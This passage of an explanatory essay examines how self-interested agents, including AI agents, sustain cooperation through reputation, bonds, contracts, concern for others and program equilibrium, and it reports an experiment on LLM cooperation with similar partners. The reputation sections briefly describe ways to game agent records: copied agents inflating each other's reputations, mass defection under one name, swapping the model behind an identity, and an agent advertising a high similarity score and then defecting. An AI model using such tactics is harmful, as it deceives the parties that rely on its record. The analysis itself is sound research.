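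According to Greif, the traders hired one another as agents and passed on news of misconduct in their business letters. If an agent cheated one member, all the others refused to employ him until he made amends. In about 1055, for example, traders accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement. Greif reads the letters as showing that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated the victim.

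Greif also explained why a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott. An honest agent would lose future work with the whole group if he cheated. A known cheat has already lost most of that work, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest, and hiring someone else is cheaper. Greif adds that a member of the group could cheat a known cheat without losing his own good name, much as someone under the simple standing rule can refuse to help a defector.

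Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They found no good evidence of a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively, and pointed to traders who did business with outsiders and took disputes to court. Greif replied that year that they had misread the documents, and that courts could do little about most dealings with distant agents. The historian Jessica Goldberg, who also studied the letters, concluded that merchants relied on both reputation and legal institutions.

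Nobody in this dispute denies that reputation mattered to the traders. They disagree about whether the whole group enforced it and how much it depended on the courts. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that reputation can support long-distance trade, but poor evidence that it can do so alone.

### What a small doubt can do

An agent that is about to retire has little future business to protect. Retaliation has the same problem, because two selfish agents will defect from the start if they know which round is the last. But this happens only if each is certain that the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, showed that a small doubt is enough to stop them from defecting from the start.

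Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is a reciprocator, who always plays tit-for-tat, and assumes the worst case, that B will always defect if it is selfish. With n rounds left, A can defect throughout and get 1 per round, plus an extra 2 in the first round if B is a reciprocator, for an expected total of n + 0.02. Or A can cooperate until B defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. If B is selfish, this yields n − 1, because A gets 0 in the first round. If B is a reciprocator, it yields 2n + 1. Trying cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever n is more than 100.

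A selfish B can work this out too. If it defects early, it reveals that it is selfish and can expect only about 1 per round from then on, so it prefers to act like a reciprocator and get 2 per round until the end is near. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt and not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the agents cooperate in almost every round.

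Selfish agents can cooperate for a very long time, but here they do it because a partner might not be an ordinary selfish agent. That partner does not have to care about anyone's welfare, since it could play tit-for-tat out of habit. In another version of the model, though, each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of doubt players have about a partner. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, with other small doubts, long finite games can have almost any outcome the folk theorem allows.

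### New names, copies and anonymous crowds

A bad record is a penalty only if it stays with the agent that earned it. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play a video game in which they picked apples from an orchard. The apples grew only if someone spent time cleaning a river some distance away. Groups succeeded when players could identify one another and track contributions, and failed when everyone was anonymous. Learning programs showed the same difference, but Hughes and colleagues had built in an aversion to having a worse reputation than their peers. This result therefore does not show that agents interested only in apples would learn to protect their reputations.

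Online, a person with a bad reputation can often start again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If everyone cooperates with newcomers, a defector can get a payoff of 3, change its name and get 3 again, while honest agents get 2.

Established members can prevent this by defecting against every newcomer at its first meeting and requiring the newcomer to cooperate anyway to earn a good record. An agent that changes its name after each defection then gets 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 per round it would get by keeping its name. But honest newcomers also get 0 at their first meeting, and the two agents together get 3 instead of the 4 they would get if both cooperated. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in large populations where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium allows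 much more cooperation than this.

AI agents are even harder to hold accountable through their records, because their owners can copy them. An owner can have two copies help each other. Each time, the helper loses 1 and the other copy gains 2, so the owner comes out ahead by 1 while both copies build excellent records. If 1,000 copies work under one name, they can all defect before others find out, gaining 1,000 while ruining only one reputation. An owner can also replace the model behind a name, after which the old record may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

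Selfish agents can in theory cooperate even if they cannot identify one another. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 how a community can punish a defection without knowing who defected. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, their later partners do the same, and cooperation gradually collapses. An agent that depends on the community's cooperation will therefore not want to defect first.

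In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed how fragile such arrangements are. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, who always defects. There will be about 100 of them, give or take 10. If a selfish agent starts defecting too, the number rises by one, which makes almost no difference to how the population behaves. The agent gains 1 whenever it meets a cooperator and loses next to nothing later. Every selfish agent can reason this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that agents in large anonymous populations almost always defect in the prisoner's dilemma if the number of committed defectors is uncertain in roughly this way.

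### Bonds, identifiers and shared records

Defenders of reputation can reply that Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem applies only where nobody can tell agents apart, and that names that are easy to replace are a flaw in a market's design. One remedy is to charge for entry. A newcomer could deposit a bond that it loses if it defects, which would deter it as a fine would. Established members could then cooperate with newcomers from the start. Friedman and Resnick warned that entry fees would keep out some honest people who expect to gain little from taking part. Somebody must also hold the bond and settle disputes, which brings back some of the outside enforcement that reputation was supposed to replace.

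They also suggested giving each person a single pseudonym that cannot be replaced. With suitable encryption, the issuer can limit each person to one pseudonym without knowing whose it is. This would spare newcomers both the dues and the fee. The scheme works for people because it is clear what counts as one person, but it is much less clear what should count as one AI agent.

Recent proposals for AI agents therefore tend to look for a person or company to hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes ways to tie an agent's actions to one. If the agent's record belongs to its owner, the owner can't escape it by copying or renaming the agent. ERC-8004, a 2025 draft standard for the public blockchain Ethereum, would instead give agents identifiers in a shared registry, along with public feedback from those who have dealt with them. The draft acknowledges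 that fake agents could inflate one another's reputations.

Shared records of this kind would reduce the private disagreements that undermined the leading eight, but agents must also use the records well, and current language models often fail to. Owners can also evade the records by closing one company and opening another. A bond could still deter such an owner, but it would have to exceed the total gain from all the deals its copies could cheat on before anyone found out.

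## The case that concern for others is needed

Bonds, fines and public records deter an agent from defecting only when it expects someone to find out. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a man who understands this.

### Hume's sensible knave

The "sensible knave" accepts that no society could last without respect for property, and he nearly always keeps the rules. He breaks them only when he can add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably damaging society. He thinks honesty is a good general policy with many exceptions, and that a wise man takes advantage of them.

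Hobbes could warn the Foole that his allies would abandon him, but Hume's knave has already considered that risk and cheats only when he thinks it is small. According to the theory of enforcement, any selfish agent would do the same.

Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that satisfies him. He thought that someone who feels no reluctance at the thought of treachery has lost a considerable motive for honesty, and expected him to act accordingly. But he replied that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to meet a temptation they can't resist and lose everyone's trust. He added that even a knave who is never caught has given up peace of mind and his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

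The first reply is a prediction about human weakness, so it would not do much to persuade an agent with better self-control. The second would persuade only someone who already values integrity. Hume also argued that a person who could choose his own desires would choose benevolent ones, because kindness is pleasant in itself and wins other people's good will. That may give the knave a reason to wish he were different, but wishing would not make him benevolent. Hume himself thought that people fail in their duties to society because they do not feel generous, not because they don't wish to be.

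Hume needed very little benevolence for the rest of his moral theory, only enough to decide a choice when nothing else was at stake. But in the running example the knave gains 1 and his partner loses 2, so concern alone would outweigh his gain only if its weight w were above 1/2. Less concern still helps, because it reduces the penalty needed. At w = 1/4, the partner's loss counts for 1/2, so an expected penalty of just over 1/2 is enough.

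### What incentives cannot reach

The modern version of Hume's argument is about information. A penalty or reward can depend only on facts that someone can observe, that the parties provided for in advance, and that they can prove to whoever enforces the agreement. In a software project, perhaps nobody saw how carefully an agent checked its code, or foresaw that a supplier would withdraw a vital component. Both agents may also know that one part of the program is badly built but be unable to prove it to a court.

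An incomplete contract leaves out such distinctions. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues add that parties sometimes leave terms vague on purpose to keep their freedom of action, and that some clauses cost too much to enforce. An agent that cares about its partner has an advantage in all these cases because it can act on what it knows without having to prove it.

### Two firms and a contract

In Huang and colleagues' example of the two firms, a contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, since anyone can check whether it delivered its part, but it can't demand high effort that nobody can verify.

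Their appendix gives a formula for adding hidden effort to a prisoner's dilemma. Applying it to the running example, and multiplying by 12 to avoid fractions, gives these payoffs once the contract has ruled out defection:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | A gets 22, B gets 22 | A gets 19, B gets 24 |
| **A slacks** | A gets 24, B gets 19 | A gets 18, B gets 18 |

Without the contract, both agents would defect and get 10 each.

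If B works hard, A gets 24 by slacking and 22 by working hard, so the best outcome, a total of 44 when both work hard, is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. If B slacks, A gets 19 by working hard and 18 by slacking. In the best equilibrium, then, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43. Huang and colleagues compare the problem that remains under the contract to a prisoner's dilemma, but these payoffs make it milder, since mutual slacking is not an equilibrium either. The agents may still fall short of 43 if they can't settle which of them will slack. In a third equilibrium, each works hard with probability 1/3 and gets 20 on average.

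Now suppose the agents care about each other. If A slacks while B works hard, A gains 2 and B loses 3. A will work hard if 3w is more than 2, so w must be above 2/3. On Huang and colleagues' scale, where w = λ/(1 + λ), that is a λ above 2. Each agent then works hard whatever the other does, and the total rises to 44.

That is about three times the level of concern, 0.22, that fitted people's choices in Dreber and colleagues' game without a cooperative equilibrium. A w of 0.6 is enough for cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma, but here the slacker would still slack.

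The selfish slacker might also prefer the contract to a world in which both agents care about each other, because it gets 24 under the contract and would get only 22 if both cared enough to work hard. Huang and colleagues prove that when defecting is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, every agent gets more from efficient cooperation than from any equilibrium of selfish agents. But their theorem compares cooperation with what happens when there is no contract.

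### The general theorem

A contract may be unable to depend on the circumstances agents face, as well as on the effort they choose. Huang and colleagues call each possible set of circumstances a state. A contract groups together the states its enforcer cannot tell apart and has to apply the same rule to every state in a group. This can cause losses when states in the same group call for different actions.

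Suppose that A sometimes finds flaws in the software, that one in ten is serious, and that only A can tell which. Repairing a serious flaw costs A 2 and saves B 4, while repairing a harmless one costs A 1 and saves B nothing. Ideally A would repair only the serious flaws, but a contract must reward all repairs equally. If the reward is below 2, A leaves the serious flaws alone. If it is 2 or more, A repairs the harmless ones as well. The best contract therefore offers no reward, and the agents miss out on a net gain of 2 for each serious flaw, or an average of 0.2 per flaw.

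Huang and colleagues call this average loss the cooperation gap. For each state, they take the highest total payoff the agents could reach and subtract the total in the best equilibrium for selfish agents under the contract. They then average over the states. They prove that, under an assumption about the available contracts, the gap is above zero whichever contract the agents choose. The gap is at least the probability of the rarest state times the smallest loss from any outcome that falls short of the best. For the flaws, this lower bound is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the true gap is 0.2.

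Concern for B solves the problem here because A can tell serious flaws from harmless ones. If w is above 1/2, then 4w is more than 2, so A repairs the serious flaws without any reward. However much A cares about B, it has no reason to repair the harmless ones. If A could not tell them apart, caring about B would not help it choose which to repair. Huang and colleagues show more generally that enough concern makes the best outcome an equilibrium, provided that the agents know which outcome is best and that no agent could gain by deviating from it without lowering the total payoff.

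They also prove that concern never destroys an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents had. Leaving such an equilibrium would not raise an agent's own payoff or the total, so giving more weight to the total cannot make leaving attractive. Concern may still add bad equilibria or make them worse. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2010 that a similar kind of altruism can be harmful in congestion games, where agents compete for shared resources such as roads. Huang and colleagues reply that these games are not social dilemmas, because whether a choice is cooperative depends on what the others do.

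### What the theorem assumes

The proof takes only a few lines because its main assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues call this assumption strict incontractibility. It holds if, under every available contract, there are some states in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium for selfish agents. In those states, selfish agents must end up with less than the highest possible total, and in the remaining states they can at most equal it, so their average loss is above zero.

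An incomplete contract does not by itself make this assumption true. Suppose B can also recognise a serious flaw, but neither agent could prove to a court that it was serious. The contract can then give B the right to buy a repair for 3. B will buy when the flaw is serious, because the repair saves it 4, and will not buy otherwise. A gains by selling, because repairing a serious flaw costs it 2. Two selfish agents therefore get the best outcome every time, even though the contract has no term for how serious a flaw is.

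*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) omits this qualification when it cites the theorem as proof that no mechanism can eliminate the gap under incomplete contracts. The theorem needs the stronger assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often that assumption holds.

### How often the assumption holds

Huang and colleagues' appendix proves the assumption in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, an agent can defect and leave the same evidence as if it had cooperated. Any reward that depends on that evidence is the same in both cases, so it cannot offset the gain from defecting. The same logic applies to hidden effort. If B works hard and the contract pays A a bonus of 10 for delivering its part, A gets 34 by slacking and 32 by working hard.

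Evidence is often poor but still of some use. Suppose slacking raises the chance of a serious bug in A's part of the software from 10% to 15%, and the contract charges A for such a bug. Slacking then adds 5% of the charge to A's expected costs, so a charge above 40 outweighs the 2 that A gains by slacking. Even a careful agent would have to pay the charge one time in ten. A higher fixed fee could compensate A on average, though some owners would refuse the risk.

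The other case in the appendix limits how much A can pay. If the limit is 20, the charge adds at most 1 to the expected cost of slacking, and A will slack. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply when payments are unlimited, but few agents have unlimited funds. The theorem also does not apply to complete contracts, and simple, well-documented exchanges may come close to those.

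Contracts can be very effective when an enforcer can verify the actions themselves. Tewolde and colleagues cite work in which some contracts leave no inefficient equilibrium, although the gains may go mostly to one side. They also cite Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that players who promise side payments separately do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The players need to be able to make a joint agreement.

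Economists have argued for decades about how much incomplete contracts matter. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole claimed in 1999 that parties often don't need to describe future events if they can estimate the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. The contract can instead set out what each party may demand after the event, much as B could demand a repair for 3. Critics, including Oliver Hart, John Moore and Ilya Segal, doubted that real parties could manage such complex arrangements or keep the promise not to renegotiate. For example, if a contract penalises both sides whenever their accounts differ, both will want to cancel the penalty once they have disagreed. These arrangements also require both parties to know what happened, so they help little when only A can recognise a serious flaw.

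AI may remove some of the gaps in contracts that exist only because clauses are expensive to write. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites economists who speculate that AI agents could make tailored agreements much cheaper. But cheaper drafting would not show how carefully an agent had worked.

Huang and colleagues defend their assumption partly with the general view that complete contracts are unrealistic. That view is probably right, but it does not sufficiently support the assumption, because an incomplete contract can still be efficient. Their two cases show that the assumption is plausible where conduct leaves little evidence or agents can pay little, but not how much real-world cooperation falls into either category.

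### Efficient and stable cooperation

Agents can also cooperate without achieving all the possible gains. In the software project, the contract raises the selfish agents' total from 20 to 43, out of a possible 44. Neither agent can gain by departing from the arrangement on its own. If they take turns slacking over many projects, each averages 21.5. Penalties therefore secure 23 of the 24 possible units of gain, and only the last unit requires concern.

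The loss would be far larger if defection itself left no evidence. No contract could then improve on the 10 each that the agents get without one, so the selfish agents would lose all 24 units. The theorem covers both cases, but it gives no reason to think that defection typically leaves no evidence. It supports the claim that selfish agents cannot obtain some gains, but gives much weaker support to the claim that their cooperation cannot last.

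The highest total is also not always the best goal. Agents that gave each other's payoffs as much weight as their own would choose an outcome that gives one of them 44 and the other nothing over one that gives each of them 21. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the total can be unfair, and they designed their experiments so that the outcome with the highest total was also fair.

### What people do with a lost wallet

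In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd tested whether real people resist the knave's temptation. According to Scientific American, the project grew out of a small pilot in Finland in 2013. It eventually used more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries.

Research assistants handed wallets to employees at the counters of banks, hotels, theatres, post offices and public offices. They said they had found the wallet on the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was transparent, so the employee could see a shopping list, a key and business cards with a local-sounding name and an e-mail address. Some wallets also held local currency worth about $13. The researchers recorded whether the employee e-mailed the supposed owner.

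Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with $13 and 72% of those with about $94. A University of Michigan summary compares the 72% with the worldwide figures, which makes the increase look larger than it was.

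According to the University of Zurich, many academic economists and members of the public expected the opposite, that people would be less likely to return wallets containing more money. Fear of being caught does not explain the results well. The owner had no obvious way to find out who had the wallet, and the researchers found no sign that security cameras or onlookers accounted for the pattern.

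Cohn and his colleagues proposed two motives, altruism and the wish not to see oneself as a thief. Their evidence for altruism is that, in the same three countries, employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key. A key is valuable only to its owner, so it should matter mainly to a finder who cares about the owner.

Altruism alone does not easily explain the effect of money. A finder who keeps $94 gains as much as the owner loses, so for anyone with a w below 1, keeping $94 should be more tempting than keeping $13. Self-image explains the effect better, because a person who ignores an empty wallet may feel careless, while one who pockets $94 is likely to feel like a thief. Maréchal told the University of Michigan that the aversion to feeling like a thief can be stronger than the financial motive. Hume's answer to the knave also relied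 on a person's satisfaction with his own conduct. But wanting to be honest is different from caring about the owner of the wallet. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people cooperate for reasons other than penalties more strongly than the claim that concern for others is the main reason.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, suggests that the person who handed over the wallet may also have prompted the employee to be honest, having apparently decided not to keep it. That could have raised the reporting rate in every version. It would explain the effect of money only if giving up a larger sum set a stronger example, which is possible.

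A replication in ten Chinese cities raised a more serious doubt about using e-mails to measure honesty. Qian Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that employees e-mailed the owner in only about a quarter of cases, but had kept roughly three quarters of the wallets safe for collection. Counting e-mails may therefore understate honesty, and by different amounts in different countries. It is less clear that this could explain the effect of money, which appeared in 38 of 40 countries. Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the original experiment for the journal *Science*, told Scientific American that this pattern was "a very clear, robust finding".

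Some of the people who received the wallets may have written to the owner simply because it was their job. They were at work, often in places with a procedure for lost property, and such procedures may be stricter about cash.

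## A third view: commitments, rules and mutual transparency

A hotel clerk may return a lost wallet because the hotel's procedure requires it, without fearing a penalty or caring about the owner. Many people likewise keep promises simply because they made them. Several philosophers and game theorists have tried to show that such agents can do better for themselves than agents that always take the best available payoff.

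### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) responds to Hobbes's Foole, who would break agreements whenever doing so benefited him. Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself at the moment of choice. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with partners it expects to do the same, and defects against everyone else. It need not care about its partners' welfare.

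A constrained maximiser has to recognise other constrained maximisers. Gauthier called agents transparent if others can see their intentions completely, and translucent if others can guess them better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) suggests that people are at least translucent, and that firms and countries may be more transparent than people because they often have to deliberate in public.

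Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers and agents meet at random. Let u be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let v be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and cooperates while the other defects. In every other case both defect and get 1.

With the running example's payoffs, a constrained maximiser gains 1 over mutual defection when it meets its own kind and both recognise it, and loses 1 when it makes the mistake. Its expected payoff is 1 + ru − (1 − r)v. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever it fools a constrained one, so it expects 1 + 2rv. The constrained maximiser does better when

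u/v > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, the ratio must be above 3. For example, if constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time, they must misjudge fewer than 20% of the straightforward maximisers they meet. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must be above 11, so the disposition is hard to establish. Even if almost the whole population is constrained, the ratio must be above 2.

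An obvious objection is that an agent could do better by only seeming constrained. It would get 3 from partners who trusted it, while an honest agent would get 2. If pretenders pass for constrained maximisers as often as real ones do, u/v in the formula is 1, and constraint isn't advantageous in any population. Gauthier's argument therefore works only where real constraint is much easier to recognise than an imitation of it.

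Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added that constrained maximisers may exploit each other by accident when only one of them recognises the other. He also argued that the model is defective as an account of strategic choice, because it applies only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r, u and v depend on what they choose, so the newcomer can't take them as given.

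Other critics accept that the disposition may benefit those who have it, but deny that this makes acting on it rational. Once A's partner has committed itself to cooperating, A would still gain 1 by defecting. Gauthier concedes, as Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, that acting morally may be worse for us and that we may know it. Gauthier thought such acts were still rational because they come from a disposition that it was rational to have. Parfit disagreed. In his example, a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that the robber's threats stop working. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

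That dispute about the word "rational" has a practical side. If A can see that defecting will benefit it when the time comes, its partner can see this too, and has little reason to trust A's present intention to cooperate. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided this difficulty by asking how someone should design an agent rather than what an agent should decide during a game. A designer can build an agent that is unable to reconsider. People mostly can't do this to themselves, so Gauthier needs to explain how a person's disposition could stay fixed.

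### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that consciously pursuing your own interest often keeps you from attaining it, much as nobody can be spontaneous on purpose. He argued that emotions such as sympathy and guilt solve this problem because people don't choose them and can't easily switch them off.

A person whose sympathy for her partners gives her a concern weight w of 0.6 is above the threshold of 1/2, so she cooperates even if nobody will ever know. If such people can recognise and choose one another as partners, each gets a payoff of 2, while people whom nobody trusts get 1. She ends up better off than they do, but she cooperates out of sympathy, not to gain this advantage. If the advantage were her motive, she would have a reason to drop her sympathy as soon as her partner had committed himself.

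A review in The New York Review of Books described a seeming paradox in the claim that emotional people do better than calculating, selfish ones. The claim is less puzzling once we separate a person's motive from the process that produced it. Natural selection may have favoured sympathy because sympathetic people prospered, but a sympathetic person wants her partner to do well for his own sake.

All this depends on the signal being honest. Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that if people could easily copy the outward signs of an emotion, others would stop relying on them, and copying would no longer help. Blushing is a plausible example of a sign that few people can produce or suppress at will. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read such signs by letting small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-shot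 prisoner's dilemma. The players predicted their partners' choices better than chance, though they made many mistakes. This is some evidence of translucency, but the conversations may also have created sympathy or led to promises, so the result does not show that the players were detecting a fixed disposition.

Frank's second argument concerns impatience. Suppose an agent's partner plays grim trigger, but the agent's discount factor δ is only 0.4, below the 1/2 needed for cooperation. Defecting is then worth a third of a unit more than cooperating, so guilt felt today would change the agent's choice if it outweighed that gain. Collins notes that this solution is roundabout, since evolution might have produced better foresight instead of offsetting impatience with guilt, and that the story might not be true.

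In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argued that Frank's theory is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation, which they thought critics had refuted. Both theories do fail if impostors are convincing enough. But the complaint that a constrained maximiser acts against its own aims does not apply to someone with real sympathy, who at w = 0.6 is doing what she most wants to do.

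### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents could be far more transparent than people. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modeled the extreme case, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before moving. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that a "program" in this sense could also be a company's bylaws or a country's constitution.

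The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, both copies cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits a different program, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and have no court to enforce it. But both players must be sure that the code they see is the code that will run.

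Always defecting remains an equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts that Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. Transparency, like repetition, therefore supports unequal bargains as well as equal ones.

CliqueBot is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to a copy of the code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the original will now defect against the copy. Two firms that wrote the same rule in slightly different words would defect against each other and get 1 each.

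A natural repair is to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. A could simulate B's program and copy its move. But if B's program does the same, A's simulation of B has to simulate A, which has to simulate B, and neither ever moves. One way to stop the regress is to have each program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and run the simulation otherwise. Eventually some simulated program cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, and so on back up the chain, so both real programs cooperate.

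If ε is 0.1, the chain averages ten runs. A program that always defects would face a cooperating partner one time in ten and average a payoff of 1.2, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is below 1/2. Larger groups are harder, because with three players each simulation may have to start two more, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

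In the other main repair, described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), programs cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets two such programs cooperate even though each seems to be waiting for the other. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

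If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional from their code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, and each program will find that proof and cooperate. Real programs can't search forever, but Duclaux and colleagues recount a later result that mutual cooperation still follows if the limit on proof length is large enough. The programs can cooperate even if their code is written differently. A defector can't exploit such a program, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

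The proof-based program also cooperates with a partner that cooperates unconditionally, and *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes this cooperation as wasted. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" avoids it by cooperating only if its partner would otherwise defect, so it gets a payoff of 3 against an unconditional cooperator, where a constrained maximiser would accept 2. Mutual transparency does not protect the unconditional cooperator from this exploitation, whereas an agent with w above 1/2 would cooperate with it.

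Full transparency is rare. A company may let others question its AI model without showing them its internal workings, and those of a large model are much harder to analyse than a one-line rule. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extended the theory to programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs became more common.

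### Cooperation between similar agents

Sometimes an agent knows only that its partner thinks the way it does. Suppose A faces an exact replica of itself. Whatever reasoning leads A to a choice will lead the replica to the same one, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1. This seems to give A a selfish reason to cooperate.

Philosophers still disagree about this argument. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome it gives A reason to expect. It favors cooperating, because A's cooperation is evidence that the replica cooperates too. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. A's choice doesn't affect the replica's, and A gets 1 more by defecting whatever the replica does, so this theory recommends defecting.

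Anyone who accepts the evidential argument can extend it to partners that are only somewhat similar. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability s and the opposite choice otherwise. A expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above 3/4. The threshold is lower if B copies A's choice with probability s and otherwise defects. A then expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above 1/2.

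*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether language models reason in this way. The experimenters told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of decisions when the similarity level was 80%, but it never cooperated at higher levels. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random throughout.

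The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly weren't acting out of kindness towards their own kind. A language model acting as judge found that concern for total welfare was mostly absent, while maximising its own payoff was an important consideration for every model. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose. The models that calculated expected payoffs usually assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, which gives the threshold of 1/2. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but here it fits the behaviour fairly well.

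The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. In a further experiment, the experimenters told five of them where the score came from, such as a test of moral judgement, a personality test, or random die rolls and coin tosses, but the source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when these came from dice or coins. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated these scores as noise, although at a score of 100% one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. In the first experiment, three models had cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

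This undermines the evidential argument for their cooperation. A score justifies cooperating only if it is evidence of what the partner will do, and a partner whose dice happened to match is no more likely to cooperate. A selfish agent can also cheat easily by advertising a high score and then defecting.

Similarity scores based on the models' actual answers had mixed results. When the scores measured agreement on moral or personality questions, models playing one another averaged about 1.7, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. Agreement on a very difficult exam was low, and when scores were based on it, the average was only 1.02. But when the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they rated one another as far more alike than their answers were, and the average rose to 1.62.

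### Enforcement, concern or neither

Program equilibrium is enforcement in another form. A player that submits a defecting program gets 1 instead of 2, because the other program retaliates in the same move. This retaliation needs no future round, and no injured party has to decide afterwards whether a threat is worth carrying out.

The emotions Frank discusses support cooperation in different ways. Sympathy is concern for others, whatever evolutionary advantage produced it. Anger supports enforcement because it can make threats of retaliation believable. Guilt may come from sympathy for the victim, but it can also stop a person from breaking a promise to someone whose welfare doesn't matter to her. Her motive is then neither concern for others nor fear of a penalty.

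Gauthier's constrained maximiser is harder to classify. Other agents refuse to cooperate with those that look unconstrained, which gives an agent a reason to acquire the disposition to constrain itself, much as reputation gives it a reason to behave well. But once its partner has committed, the constrained maximiser could take 3 with no later penalty. It still settles for 2, even though it doesn't care about the partner. It is then following a rule, as is an AI agent that keeps a promise nobody enforces.

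Cooperation from similarity also involves neither a penalty nor concern for others. This appeals to designers of platforms where AI agents meet because, as Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, they can't assume that every participant in an open system has received the same moral instructions.

*Cooperation Without Kindness or Strategy*, a forum post, offers a thought experiment that helps separate these motives. You are playing a prisoner's dilemma with your clone and learn that the clone has already cooperated. On the usual evidential reasoning, you should now defect, because your choice is no longer evidence about the clone's. A constrained maximiser would cooperate if the two of you had an agreement, and an agent with w above 1/2 would cooperate without one.

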